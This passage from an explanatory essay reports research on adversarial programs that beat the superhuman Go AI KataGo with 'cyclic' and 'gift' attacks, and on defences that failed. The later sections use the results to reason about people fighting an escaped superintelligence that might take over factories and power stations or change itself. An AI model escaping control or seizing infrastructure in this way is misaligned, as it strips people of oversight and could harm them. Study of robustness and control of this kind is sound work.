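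The researchers repeated the training against the modified program and found a better attack. The new attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger, and often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the stones. The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but this "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined about 10 million positions before each move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

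People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the program's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other superhuman programs that cyclic attacks have beaten.

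KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attack stopped working, but it worked again after the attackers trained their program further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) appears to contain the most recent detailed tests of defences. It covers KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions, nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, and a program with a different kind of neural network. New attacks beat all three. The table shows attackers' results against various versions of KataGo. The third column gives the amount of search, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

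| KataGo version | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence for longer | "Gift" attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
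| May 2024, same defence for longer still | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But the new attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues note that humans can easily tell a novice how to defend against the cyclic attack, whereas KataGo failed to learn a general defence from a great many examples.

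### Why a board game flatters the weaker side

These results show that an agent can be far better than people at a task and still have weaknesses that a much worse player can exploit. But the attackers had advantages that people fighting a superintelligence might lack. The rules of Go allow KataGo only to place a stone or pass. It can't bribe the referee or switch off the other computer, so the board has no equivalent of the third site. The organisers of Shin's match could also limit KataGo's thinking time. Nobody could do that to a superintelligence that had escaped, and it would probably think faster than people. It could also attack the handicap, for instance by taking over the factories and power stations that gave people their advantage.

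Repeated play helped the attackers too. Their program began with random moves and lost most of its early games, but those losses used up only computing time. In a real conflict, some defeats would be final, so people couldn't keep losing while they learned. KataGo's network was also fixed, so the same trick could work in game after game. A superintelligence might work out what had happened after a single loss.

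Wang and colleagues could also run KataGo's network on any position they liked, and their program used it to predict KataGo's replies. This copy gave them an excellent model of their opponent, so their win is not an example of beating an opponent one cannot model. Human players have since won without such access, but they used a trick the program had already found. AI companies have copies of their own systems and could look for weaknesses in them before a conflict began. If a system later escaped and changed itself, the copy would become a less reliable guide.

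In other ways, Go may be harder for the weaker side than the real world would be. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected Go programs to be easy to defend. KataGo is far better than any human, its opponents have few legal moves, and all its training consists of playing to win. If it still has blind spots, a superintelligence with less practice against hostile opponents may have some too. Wang and colleagues allow, however, that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

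People's lead over a newly built AI system would also be worth much more than two stones, because they would own its hardware and control its electricity. Shin's second game suggests using such a lead early, to settle as much as possible before the stronger player can complicate matters. But Shin knew he started about 18 points ahead, and people may not be able to tell how much of their lead is left.
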